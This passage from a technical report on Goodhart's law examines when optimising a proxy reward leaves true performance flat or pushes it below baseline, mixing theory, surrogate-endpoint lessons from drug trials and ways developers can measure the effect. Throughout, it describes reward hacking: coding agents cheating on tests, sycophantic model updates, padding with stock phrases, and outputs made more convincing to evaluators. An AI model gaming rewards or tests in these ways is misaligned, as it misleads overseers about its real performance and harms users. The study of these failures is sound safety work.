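| Contract reviewer, stock phrases | judge's pass rate | precision | earlier prompt | decoupling | low |
| Answers and programs, correctness alone | automatic reward | answer key or full tests | starting model | undetermined | sample too small |
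| CoastRunners boat | game points | OpenAI's description | untrained agent | undetermined | no baseline score |
| Five simulated controllers of increasing size | flawed reward | intended reward | none | undetermined | no baseline |
| Search agent paid for good habits | five-part reward | exact match | untrained model | undetermined | no baseline score |
| Audits of cheating agents | tests passed | tasks solved honestly | none | undetermined | no baseline |
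| ChatGPT update of April 2025 | user approval | none | late-March version | undetermined | no true score |
| All tweets in the ranked feed | engagement | users' stated wishes | chronological feed | improvement | medium, and tiny |
| Absent Supervisor gridworld | visible reward | hidden reward | untrained model | improvement | medium |
| Chat answers against a cautious ensemble | combined reward models | "gold" reward model | starting model | improvement, no decline seen | medium |

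### Errors unrelated to true value

Write V for an output's true value and X for the proxy's error, so that the proxy score is U = V + X. Suppose first that V and X are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. If both follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), Gao and colleagues show that the expected true value of an output with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

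With equal variances, the fraction is one half, because V and X then differ only in their averages and each contributes half of any excess. Each extra unit of proxy therefore brings half a unit of true value. The gap between the proxy and true scores grows without limit, but the true score keeps rising.

The average true value rises more slowly as best-of-n samples more answers, because very high proxy scores are rare. If the true value and the proxy's error each have variance 1, the gain is about 1.8 with 100 answers, 2.7 with 10,000 and 3.4 with a million. Someone with noisy measurements could easily mistake the later part of that curve for a plateau.

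The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider keeping only outputs with a proxy score above t. If the error's tail is heavier than the true value's by more than a factor of t, the expected true value returns to the baseline as t grows. This happens because a very high proxy score then almost always comes from a very large error, and since the error is independent of the true value, the output is otherwise an ordinary draw. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

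A KL penalty doesn't guarantee that a higher proxy score brings a higher true score. Suppose the proxy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. A policy could produce errors above 1,000 in 1 percent of its outputs and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score would rise by about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. It could get the same gain at a KL divergence of 0.00015 by producing errors above a million in one output out of 100,000. The true score would hardly move in either case. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed error, but training may not find them, and the reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

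"Catastrophic" in their title therefore means losing the whole gain. Under independence, selecting for the proxy cannot push the expected true value below the baseline, and the proof takes two lines:

1. An output with true value v passes the threshold t with probability w(v) = P(X ≥ t − v). Because X behaves the same way for every v, w(v) never falls as v rises.
2. E[V | U ≥ t] = E[V] + Cov(V, w(V)) / E[w(V)], and the covariance between V and a function that never falls as V rises cannot be negative.

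The same argument applies to best-of-n and any other rule that gives more weight to higher proxy scores. In this model, a reversal requires some link between error and value, however noisy the proxy is.

### Errors linked to true value

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula that needs no independence. The ideal policy for a proxy with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies each output's original probability by e^(U/λ) and rescales. For a given prompt, this changes the average true score by

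Cov(V, e^(U/λ)) / E[e^(U/λ)],

where both terms are averages under the starting model. The policy ends below its baseline exactly when the covariance is negative. With a strong penalty, the exponential is nearly a straight line, so the sign matches the ordinary correlation between proxy and true value. As the penalty weakens, the outputs with the highest proxy scores dominate, however rare they were.

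In an invented example, there are three kinds of answer, each scored on a proxy and on the true measure. Ordinary answers make up 90 percent and score 0 on both. Good answers make up 9.9 percent and score 2 on both. Exploits make up the remaining 0.1 percent and score 6 on the proxy and −10 on the true measure. The correlation between the two measures is 0.70.

| Penalty weight λ | No optimisation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
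|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy score | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.91 |
| Average true score | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 | −1.26 |

With enough optimization pressure, the average true score approaches the true score of the outputs with the highest proxy scores. It falls below the baseline if those outputs are worse than the starting system's average.

A proxy that is useful at first can become harmful only if error and true value are related differently among rare outputs than among common ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines the case where the proxy is the sum of true value V and error X, which are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Each extra unit of proxy then brings, on average, (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) units of true value. That ratio has the same sign as the correlation between proxy and true value, so a helpful proxy never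 turns harmful in this case.

Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 answers and constructed a proxy that equaled the true score except in the highest-scoring slice, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Under best-of-n, the true score rose and then fell. When the disagreement was confined to the top 5 percent, a gentler selection rule tuned to the true score already beat best-of-n by 10 percent at about 50 answers.

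### Competition for limited effort

High-scoring outputs are often bad because producing them uses up resources that good work needs. Suppose a system has 10 units of effort for each task. A unit spent on quality adds 1 to both the proxy score and the true score. A unit spent on display, such as confident phrasing or padding, adds 2 to the proxy score and nothing to the true score.

| Stage | Quality | Display | Idle | Proxy | True score |
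|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Early | 7 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 7 |
| Middle | 6 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 6 |
| Late | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Both scores can rise while the system still has idle effort. After that, each unit of effort moved from quality to display adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true score. If display took no effort, the system would put all 10 units into quality, and its true score would stay at 10 while display kept raising the proxy. This second case is decoupling, and it differs from the first only because the exploit doesn't displace useful work.

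Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. They assume that people value several attributes of the world, that limited resources force trade-offs among them, and that the proxy counts only some. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, since otherwise the system could sacrifice a little more of it to improve an attribute that counts. They also prove that the total loss can be arbitrarily large if no feasible gain elsewhere makes up for an extreme loss in one attribute and the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

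Their example is a content feed whose value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four numbers cannot add up to more than 100, and the proxy counts only the first two. If the feed starts at 2, 2, 6 and 6, its total value is 16. The total could rise to 20 with all four at 5, but if no attribute can go below zero, the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is then 14.1, which is below the baseline of 16, so this case is a reversal. If the feed had started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, the same final state would be above its baseline of 12, and the case would be a past-peak decline.

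The scarce resource can also be time. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching a goal, but then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward differs from the true reward only in that it adds M/20 for each step the agent stays at an intermediate stage. If the wait after reaching the goal is much longer than 20 steps, the agent earns more by staying at that stage, so it never reaches the goal. A small error in the reward is enough to cause this because the agent can collect the extra reward at every step.

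Rewarded and omitted attributes do not always compete, though. The Riverraid planes rewarded for surviving also scored more points.

### Running into a wall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why the true score can rise before it falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. The proxy increases steadily in one direction across this shape and the true score in another. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both scores until the policy reaches a side. To raise the proxy further, the policy must then move along that side, which may lower the true score.

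In an invented two-dimensional example, the proxy is 2x + y, the true score is 2x − y, and x cannot exceed 3. The directions in which the two scores rise fastest are 53 degrees apart. Starting from zero and following the proxy's gradient, the policy reaches the limit on x at x = 3 and y = 1.5, where the true score is 4.5. After that, it can raise the proxy only by increasing y, which lowers the true score by the same amount. If y is capped at 4, the true score ends at 2, which is a past-peak decline. If y can reach 8, the true score ends at −2, which is a reversal. If the true score were 2x instead, it would stay at 6 as y increased, which is decoupling.

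The wall plays the same role as the exhausted effort budget, and reaching it changes how fast the proxy rises. In this example, the proxy gain per unit of distance drops from 2.2 to 1 at the wall. Karwowski and colleagues use such drops in a stopping rule, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but using it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

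### Strong, weak, benign and absent

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify failures by the correlation between proxy and true value among the outputs with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. They also describe the weak form as useless over-optimisation and the strong form as harmful, but the correlation does not track the average true score that closely. In these three of their examples, the error is independent of the value:

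| True value | Error | Form | Average true value as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| evenly spread from 0 to 1 | exponential | weak | rises, then levels off |
| bell curve | bell curve | weak | keeps rising |
| evenly spread from 0 to 1 | power law (heavy-tailed) | strong | rises, then falls back to the baseline |

Only the first case is decoupling. In the second, the correlation fades because the selected outputs have similar proxy scores, but the true value keeps improving. In the third, the true value falls from its peak, but under independence it cannot end below the baseline.

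El-Mhamdi and Hoang produce a reversal by giving the worst outputs the heaviest-tailed errors, which makes the expected true value fall without limit. The errors still average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so a developer who checked only averages and variances would find nothing wrong with the proxy.

Majka and El-Mhamdi define the forms of Goodhart's law mainly by where the true value ends up. The law is absent if the value reaches its maximum and the correlation stays positive, and benign if the value reaches its maximum but the correlation vanishes. It is weak if the value stays below its maximum and strong if the value falls to its minimum. None of these definitions uses a baseline. On a scale from 0 to 100, a system that started at 50 would count as weak whether it finished at 60 or at 20, although only the drop to 20 is a reversal. A system that started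 at 0 and stayed there would count as strong even though it lost nothing.

Their own example of the strong form is a real reversal. The average value falls from 1 towards 0 because low true values go with large errors. They find that a lighter error tail makes the value fall faster as the proxy threshold rises, but it also makes any given threshold harder to pass. In the limit, the formulas give the same average value for any given small share of top outputs, such as the top one in 1,000, whatever the tail.

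### How well the explanation fits

The displacement account fits the clearest reversals in the table. A car stopped on the ramp isn't merging, a robot standing in the sprinkler isn't watering tomatoes, and a model that takes a loophole doesn't need to solve the problem. The account also fits the case of the contract reviewer, whose stock phrases probably displaced no useful work.

The results for maths answers scored by AI judges support the view that linked errors matter. If the weakest judge had only been noisier than the others, the extra noise could have slowed or cancelled any gain in accuracy, but it could not have brought accuracy down almost to zero. The judge's mistakes must have favoured answers that were less likely to be correct, unless the training itself damaged the model.

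The ranked feed shows that a fixed budget alone is not enough to predict a fall. Each highly ranked tweet takes a place from another, but users wanted the ranked tweets less than the baseline ones only when the tweets were political. Whether engagement rose or fell with value apparently depended on the topic.

Several of the plateaus are weak evidence about the error because the true score could hardly have moved. The question-answering model could only guess, the language models on the boat-race track started near the lowest possible score, and polarisation changes slowly. In such cases, there may still be a harmful link that would have caused a fall in a more capable system or over a longer period.

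The reward for answer tags does not fit the selection model. In a companion run, 24 percent of the untrained model's tagged answers were correct, close to its overall accuracy. The ideal policy in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula would make tagged answers more common but keep their relative proportions, so accuracy should have stayed near 24 percent, but it fell to 2.5 percent. Training must have changed which tagged answers the model gave, even though the reward was the same for all of them. One possibility is that the model stopped working through the problems before answering.

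Monteiro Paes and colleagues give another reason to doubt that training behaves like ideal selection. They compared several methods with the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to that limit, but three common training methods, including the one used for the answer tags, fell well short. Some of the divergence in those runs therefore added little reward. The independence argument does not rule out damage from that divergence, so it is more reliable for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

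The "gold" reward model experiments are harder to classify because the published curves don't settle which kind of error was involved. Independent, heavy-tailed errors could make the gold score peak and then return to the baseline, while linked errors could take it below the baseline. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, which implies a link. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer it saw, and go on rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

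### Which cases reach print

The table has more reversals than plateaus, but that is not evidence that reversals are more common, because researchers write up striking failures and many of these experiments used proxies that their designers expected to fail.

Selective publication can make declines look much more common than they are. Suppose true performance declines in 200 of 1,000 projects, and researchers publish half of those declines but only 2 percent of the other projects. The literature would then contain 100 declines and 16 other results, so declines would make up 86 percent of published cases but only 20 percent of all projects. Plateaus are also harder to establish, because showing that nothing changed usually takes a larger sample than showing a collapse.

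Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true score drops across all the cases they tested, which few studies do. They generated small environments and reward functions at random, and made proxies by blending the true reward with another random reward. The true score dropped from its best value in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. A run that ends below its starting point has also dropped from its best value, so at most 19.3 percent of cases were reversals.

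That ceiling applies to toy problems with a low baseline, since the least optimised policies behaved almost at random. A competent policy has more performance to lose, so the same proxies might produce reversals more often if training started from one. The blended proxies may also be better or worse than the ones developers write.

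## Measurements that could tell the two apart in a deployed system

Developers can't predict from published cases whether real performance will plateau or fall below baseline, so they have to measure it. A deployed system usually has a proxy score for every output and a true score for few or none, so developers may rely too heavily on the proxy to tell which is happening.

### Why the proxy is not enough

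The proxy rises in decoupling, past-peak decline and reversal, so a rising proxy does not distinguish them. A proxy that levels off does not either because, as Wahi notes, the true score may start to fall before the proxy stops rising.

The correlation between the two scores can't distinguish a plateau from a fall below baseline either, because it can stay high while the average true score falls, as Pan and colleagues found in their simulations.

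The gap between the proxy score and the true score widens when the true score falls, but it widens just as much when the proxy score rises by the same amount, as in this invented example.

| | Proxy | True score | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 50 | 50 | 0 | baseline |
| System A afterwards | 80 | 50 | 30 | decoupling |
| System B afterwards | 65 | 35 | 30 | reversal |

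The gap also changes if someone alters the proxy's units or adds a constant to it, so Wahi recommends reporting both scores separately. Anyone who can calculate the gap has already measured the true score and can compare it directly with the baseline.

### Two drugs that raised the same marker

Medical statisticians face the same problem. Waiting for heart attacks or deaths takes years, so researchers often measure a surrogate, an earlier marker that predicts health. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) coined "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves health, but the treatment does harm. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) adds that a strong correlation with the outcome does not make a surrogate good.

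Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe a drug for irregular heart rhythms, which are more common in people who die of heart disease. The drug reduced the irregular rhythms and won approval, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. They list three ways in which this can happen, each with a possible counterpart in AI:

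- The treatment also affects health by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Training an agent to pass tests might make its code harder to maintain.
- Something else drives both the surrogate and health. Careful contract reviewers may use standard legal terms and also find more defects, but adding the terms to a careless review finds nothing.
- The surrogate improves in some people and matters for others. An update might please users who want to chat while the quality of advice matters most to users who rarely give ratings.

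The drugs torcetrapib and dalcetrapib show how little we can learn from the surrogate. Both block a protein that moves cholesterol out of high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and people with more HDL cholesterol tend to have less heart disease. *Effects of dalcetrapib in patients with a recent acute coronary syndrome* (Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues, 2012) tested dalcetrapib. The hazard ratios below compare how quickly events occurred with and without each drug, so a ratio above 1 means they occurred faster with the drug. The ranges are 95 percent intervals.

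| | Torcetrapib | Dalcetrapib |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,067 | 15,871 |
| Rise in HDL cholesterol | 72% | 31 to 40% (placebo 4 to 11%) |
| Hazard ratio, cardiovascular events | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Deaths from any cause | hazard ratio 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) | no significant effect |
| Verdict | reversal | decoupling |

Torcetrapib raised HDL more than dalcetrapib did, but it was the drug that killed people. It also lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25 percent, so a second favourable marker would not have exposed the harm. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, attribute the difference in outcomes to the drugs' other effects. Torcetrapib had effects unrelated to its target, including higher blood pressure, and dalcetrapib barely changed LDL. They argue that drugs of this type help by lowering LDL rather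 than by raising HDL, though their affiliations include a company developing one.

The dalcetrapib result is consistent with decoupling, but the trial was not precise enough to rule out a small harm. It makes a hazard ratio above 1.16 unlikely. About 8 percent of the placebo group had an event, so a ratio of 1.16 would mean roughly 1.3 more patients with an event in every 100.

### Keeping some users on the earlier system

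Both trials compared randomly assigned groups, and a developer can do the same. When releasing an update, the developer keeps a random share of users on the previous version and measures the same true score in both groups. Random assignment spreads the influence of holidays, news and changes in what people ask evenly across the groups, whereas a comparison with last month's scores would mix those influences with the effect of the update. The developer has to count people in the group they started in, even if they stop using the system, because the update may be why they left.

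*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The experts concluded that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment. Such experiments require engineers to maintain two versions and withhold any improvement from one group. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, although at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more.

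The comparison is useful only to the extent that it measures real performance. OpenAI had a comparison group for its April 2025 update, but it measured what users liked, which was the proxy. Users in one group can also affect users in the other, as they do on social media feeds, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Another difficulty is that the newer version rarely stays fixed. If a developer keeps one group on an old version for a year while updating the other, the final difference combines the effects of every update, and good updates can mask a harmful one. Replacing that old version at each release isolates each update, but ten releases that each lose 2 points could then all pass a test that tolerates a loss of 3, for a total loss of 20. A developer can catch this by comparing each release with both the previous release and a fixed older version.

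### Expensive labels on a random sample

A developer may be able to collect true scores for a few thousand outputs even when scoring every output is too expensive. The developer samples outputs at random from each version, labels them using experts or thorough tests, and compares the two versions' success rates.

The developer can sample some outputs more heavily than others, as long as they know each output's chance of selection and weight its label by the inverse of that chance. Suppose a system produces 1,000 long answers and 9,000 short ones, and the developer labels 200 of each because exploits seem more likely in long answers. If 60 percent of the labeled long answers and 80 percent of the labeled short ones are good, the unweighted average is 70 percent. The weighted average is 78 percent, which estimates the share of all 10,000 answers that are good. Labeling extra long answers makes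 exploits easier to find but the average less precise. Here, the 400 labels estimate the average about as precisely as 260 labels would if every answer had the same chance of selection.

The number of labels depends on the smallest fall that matters, which the developer should choose before seeing the results. Write p for the baseline success rate and δ for that fall. For a one-sided 5 percent test with an 80 percent chance of success when the two versions are equally good,

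labels per group ≈ 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / δ².

With p at 60 percent, the numerator is about 2.97.

| Fall to exclude | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per group | about 29,700 | about 3,300 | about 1,200 | about 300 |

At an assumed price of $5 per label, ruling out a 3-point fall would cost $33,000 across both groups, and ruling out a 10-point fall would cost $3,000. The sample-size program *artbin* provides a check on the formula. For a success rate of 90 percent and a 5-point fall, *artbin* gives a sample size of 457 per group, and the formula gives 445.

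*Superiority and non-inferiority* describes equal performance as the usual assumption in such calculations, but it can be optimistic. Excluding a 3-point fall takes about 7,400 labels per group if the new version is really 1 point worse, and about 1,850 if it is 1 point better.

The developer needs fewer labels if both versions answer the same prompts. If one version succeeds and the other fails on 20 percent of prompts, ruling out a 3-point fall takes about 1,400 prompts, with both versions' answers labelled. This works best for single answers, because in a long conversation the user's second message depends on the first answer, so a replay soon stops resembling real use.

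The verdict depends on the interval around the measured change. These examples use a tolerated fall of 3 points and a 90 percent interval, whose lower end matches the one-sided test.

| Interval for the change in true score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −2 to +2 | decoupling, within the tolerated fall |
| −9 to −4 | reversal |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | a real fall below baseline, but smaller than the tolerated one |
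| −6 to +2 | undetermined |

The third row is technically a reversal, but the developer has decided in advance to accept it. None of these comparisons can show whether performance has fallen from an earlier peak, because two versions are too few to locate a peak.

### The true score at several levels of optimisation

To find a peak, the developer needs the true score at several levels of optimisation pressure. Best-of-n is convenient for this because the developer can adjust the pressure by changing n, and can estimate the whole curve of true score against n from one set of labelled responses.

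Khalaf and colleagues calculate it as follows. Take outputs from the starting model and convert each proxy score to a percentile u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Label the outputs and estimate r(u), the average true score at each percentile. Best-of-n returns the highest of n random percentiles, which has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average true score is

∫₀¹ r(u) · nuⁿ⁻¹ du.

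As an invented example, let r(u) = u − u²⁰. The true score rises with the proxy until about the 85th percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The integral is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20).

| Answers drawn (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy percentile | 50 | 67 | 80 | 89 | 95 | 98 |
| Average true score | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The true score peaks at 4 or 5 answers, is falling but still above its baseline (its value at n = 1) at 8, returns to that baseline at 20, and is below it at 64, which is a reversal. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm finds the peak. To detect a reversal, the developer has to look further along the curve for the point where the score drops below the baseline.

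Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the curve has at most one turning point. Its shape depends on how the true score changes at the two ends of the proxy's range.

| Near the lowest proxy scores, the true score is | Near the highest proxy scores, it is | True score as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| rising | rising | keeps rising |
| rising | falling | rises, then falls |
| falling | rising | falls, then rises |
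| falling | falling | falls from the start |

If the assumptions hold, a true score that has risen and then clearly fallen will not recover with more optimisation. An early fall is less conclusive because it could be the start of the third shape.

The algorithm needs true-score labels for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on trained reward models, using 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, and it found the best n in the runs that overoptimised. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true score, the best setting was the unoptimised model.

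The calibration is weakest at the top of the score range, because a random sample of 300 labels contains only about 9 outputs from the top 3 percent, while best-of-64 chooses its answer from there about 86 percent of the time. The developer should therefore label more of the high-scoring outputs. A change of proxy or prompt mix would also make the calibration out of date.

Best-of-n can only select answers the starting model already gives, but training can produce others. To trace a training run, the developer has to label a new sample of outputs from each of several saved checkpoints. Noise can then create a false peak. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, each with a true success rate of 60 percent, and the developer labels 300 outputs from each. The highest measured rate will be a little over 4 percentage points too high on average, so the final checkpoint will appear to have declined.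 Labelling a second sample from the apparent peak corrects this.

### Running the tasks again with the exploit closed

A fall in the true score may mean that the system has lost an ability or that it has stopped using it, as when a coding agent cheats on tasks it could have solved. The developer can tell which by closing the exploit and rerunning the same tasks with both versions. The numbers in this invented example are tasks truly solved out of 100.

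| | Exploit open | Exploit closed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40 | 40 |
| New version, ability unused | 25 | 45 |
| New version, ability lost | 25 | 25 |

Both new versions perform below baseline while the exploit is open. Closing it fixes the first, but the second needs retraining or a return to the earlier version. The run with the exploit closed therefore helps to choose a remedy, while the run with it open shows whether the deployed system has fallen below baseline.

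Running the tasks takes little effort compared with finding the exploit. Wahi describes one kind of trap, a test case whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives this answer may have seen the hidden labels. Wahi treats a match as a reason to investigate, because it can also happen by chance or through a fault in the scoring software. These cases don't count toward the quality score.

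Closing an exploit can change the task too. Blocking internet access removes published solutions, but also documentation that an honest agent would use. If the earlier version's score drops from 40 to 30 when the developer blocks access, the added difficulty probably explains part of any drop in the new version's score. The new version may also find a second exploit, or behave better than usual because it recognises the test.

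### What past updates predict

A developer with records of earlier updates can check whether updates that raised the proxy also raised the true score. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) judges a proxy by the correlation between its estimated change in an experiment and the actual long-term change in the outcome. This correlation can be low because the proxy tracks the wrong thing or because its estimates are noisy.

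Correlation alone is not enough to estimate the risk of a reversal. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use the results of past drug trials to calculate the chance that a new treatment will improve the surrogate and harm the patient. The same approach works for updates to an AI system. Suppose changes in the true score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point and have a correlation of 0.8 with changes in the proxy, and a new update raises the proxy by the average amount for past updates. If past updates raised the true score by 1 point on average, the chance that the new one lowers it is about 5 percent. If they raised it by only 0.2 points, the chance is about 37 percent, even though the correlation is the same.

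Across 200 tests at Netflix, a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95 percent of the time. Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that effects rarely change sign, and that examples of sign changes are overrepresented in publications because they are more interesting. This evidence mostly compares a business metric with its own later value, so it shows that early engagement predicts later engagement, but not whether engagement predicts what users value.

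Past experiments can also mislead in other ways. Teams tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so the records contain few long-term results for harmful updates, which matter most here. A new update may also change the proxy in a way that past updates did not. One participant gave the example of a team that learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then sends a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day-7 activity without the interest that used to produce it.

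Chance can even make changes in the proxy and the true score look related when they are not. If people with high proxy scores also tend to have high true scores, a group that happens to contain more of these people will look better on both measures, whatever the update did. Sigerson and colleagues suggest splitting each experiment into random halves and comparing the proxy's change in one half with the true score's change in the other. The update's real effect appears in both halves, but a chance imbalance in one half doesn't carry over to the other.

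### The tail of the proxy

The distribution of proxy scores is easy to examine because it requires no true-score labels. If it has a heavy tail, optimisation may produce a few enormous scores instead of real improvement.

In one test for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 answers from a chat model. They applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest scores to estimate how slowly the tail shrinks. The estimate settles at a steady value if the tail is heavy. It did not settle for the chat model's answers, and their scores looked close to a bell curve. One reward model gave ambiguous results on random strings.

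They then used an optimiser to search for strings with very high rewards. A policy that produced the best string in 1 percent of its outputs would have a KL divergence of about 13 but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. That is a poor exploit, although a stronger search might find a better one.

This is weak evidence about the risk of reversal. An exploit that occurs once in a million outputs has less than a 2 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 16,000. The theory behind the method also concerns the tail of the proxy's error, and the tail of its scores is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of that. The theory assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge seems to fail in practice.

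A light tail does not prevent a reversal either. The reward for answer tags could only be 0 or 1, so it had no tail, yet accuracy collapsed. Labels are therefore needed even when the tail is light, though a heavy tail is a reason to collect them sooner.

### Errors in the true score itself

The labels used as the true score contain mistakes too. Suppose a judge approves 90 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones. If these rates stay the same, a 10-point fall in correctness appears as a 7-point fall in approval. Approval still moves in the right direction, but detecting the fall takes about twice as many labels as it would with a perfect judge.

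The direction can be wrong if optimisation changes the error rates. In this invented example, the new version's wrong outputs are more convincing.

| | Truly correct | Wrong outputs approved | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 60% | 20% | 62% |
| New version | 50% | 50% | 70% |

A 10-point fall now looks like an 8-point gain. This danger is realistic because training had the same effect on the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

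To correct for it, the developer can have a more reliable judge relabel a random subset from each version. If that judge finds that the first one approves a share s of correct outputs and a share f of wrong ones, then

true score = (measured score − f) / (s − f).

For the new version, this gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 50 percent. The developer must estimate s and f separately for each version, because using the earlier version's error rates here would give a corrected score of 71 percent.

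According to Wahi, a check can be independent because it uses new prompts or because it uses a different judge. New prompts can reveal that a system has memorised the old ones, but they won't reveal a trick that works on the judge if the same judge scores them. A second judge can expose the trick, but will miss memorisation if the prompts stay the same. Test cases also lose their independence if the developer keeps using them to choose between versions, so Wahi recommends reserving a final set that nobody has used.

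### Harms that appear later

An experiment can also end before the effect on the true score appears. In one described by Sigerson and colleagues, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

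Bing deliberately gave some users less relevant search results. Those users put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and returned less often. The first stage might have looked like an improvement if judged by the number of queries.

Workshop participants said that changes to content ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half their eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test would measure about 28 percent of it and a three-month test about 88 percent. A short test would therefore underestimate the effect. If the effect changes sign over time, as in the Facebook experiment, a short test can show the wrong direction, however many people take part.

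The data may also leave out the users who matter. Short experiments overrepresent frequent users and can omit anyone who wasn't active at the time. Random samples of outputs have a similar flaw, because people who gave up on a system no longer generate any.

### Harm to a minority

An average that stays level can hide people who are worse off. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can harm some people even if it makes nobody's surrogate worse and improving the surrogate harms nobody. The harm comes from some effect of the treatment other than its effect on the surrogate.

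A randomised experiment can't count the people who would succeed only with the earlier version, because each person uses only one version. Suppose 60 percent succeed with each version. They could be the same people, in which case nobody has lost anything. Or 40 percent could succeed only with the earlier version, another 40 percent only with the new one, and the remaining 20 percent with both. The experiment would give the same result in either case.

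Unlike drug researchers, AI developers can give the same task to both the earlier and the new version. If each solves 60 of 100 tasks but the new one fails 15 that the earlier one solved, those 15 are worth examining. Some of those failures will be due to chance, so the developer should also run the earlier version twice and count how many of its results change. If most of the remaining failures are on medical questions, for example, the new version is worse than the earlier one for the people who ask them, even though the average is unchanged.

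A random sample can contain too few outputs from a small group to show whether performance fell there. If medical questions make up 1 percent of use, a random sample of 3,300 outputs contains only about 33 of them. Ruling out even a 10-point fall on medical questions would take about 300 labels per version if their baseline success rate is also 60 percent, so the developer would have to sample them far more heavily than their share of use.

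## What each pattern asks of a monitoring system

Decoupling wastes the optimisation that brought no improvement and leaves the developer too confident in the system. A reversal does harm each time someone uses the system:

extra failures = tasks per day × share handled by the new version × fall in success rate × days until rollback is complete.

Suppose a system handles a million tasks a day and an update lowers its success rate by 8 percentage points. That causes 80,000 extra failures a day if the updated version handles every task, and 4,000 if it handles 5 percent of them. An update that raises the score but leaves the success rate unchanged causes no extra failures, so the developer can take weeks to confirm the plateau.

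### Futility and harm in clinical trials

Medical researchers already separate these two reasons for stopping. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft from the US drug regulator, describes committees independent of a trial's sponsor that review results as they accumulate and recommend whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. A committee may recommend stopping for harm or for futility, meaning the trial is unlikely to show the benefit its designers hoped for.

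Ellenberg and Shaw (2022), in *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, explain how committees judge futility by conditional power, the chance that a trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining data. In their example, researchers hope that a drug will raise survival from 25 to 50 percent, but early patients do slightly worse with it than without it. If the drug had the hoped-for effect in all remaining patients, conditional power would be 63 percent after a quarter of the trial, 17 percent at the halfway point and below 1 percent after two thirds. Committees commonly consider stopping a trial when conditional power drops below 10 to 20 percent.

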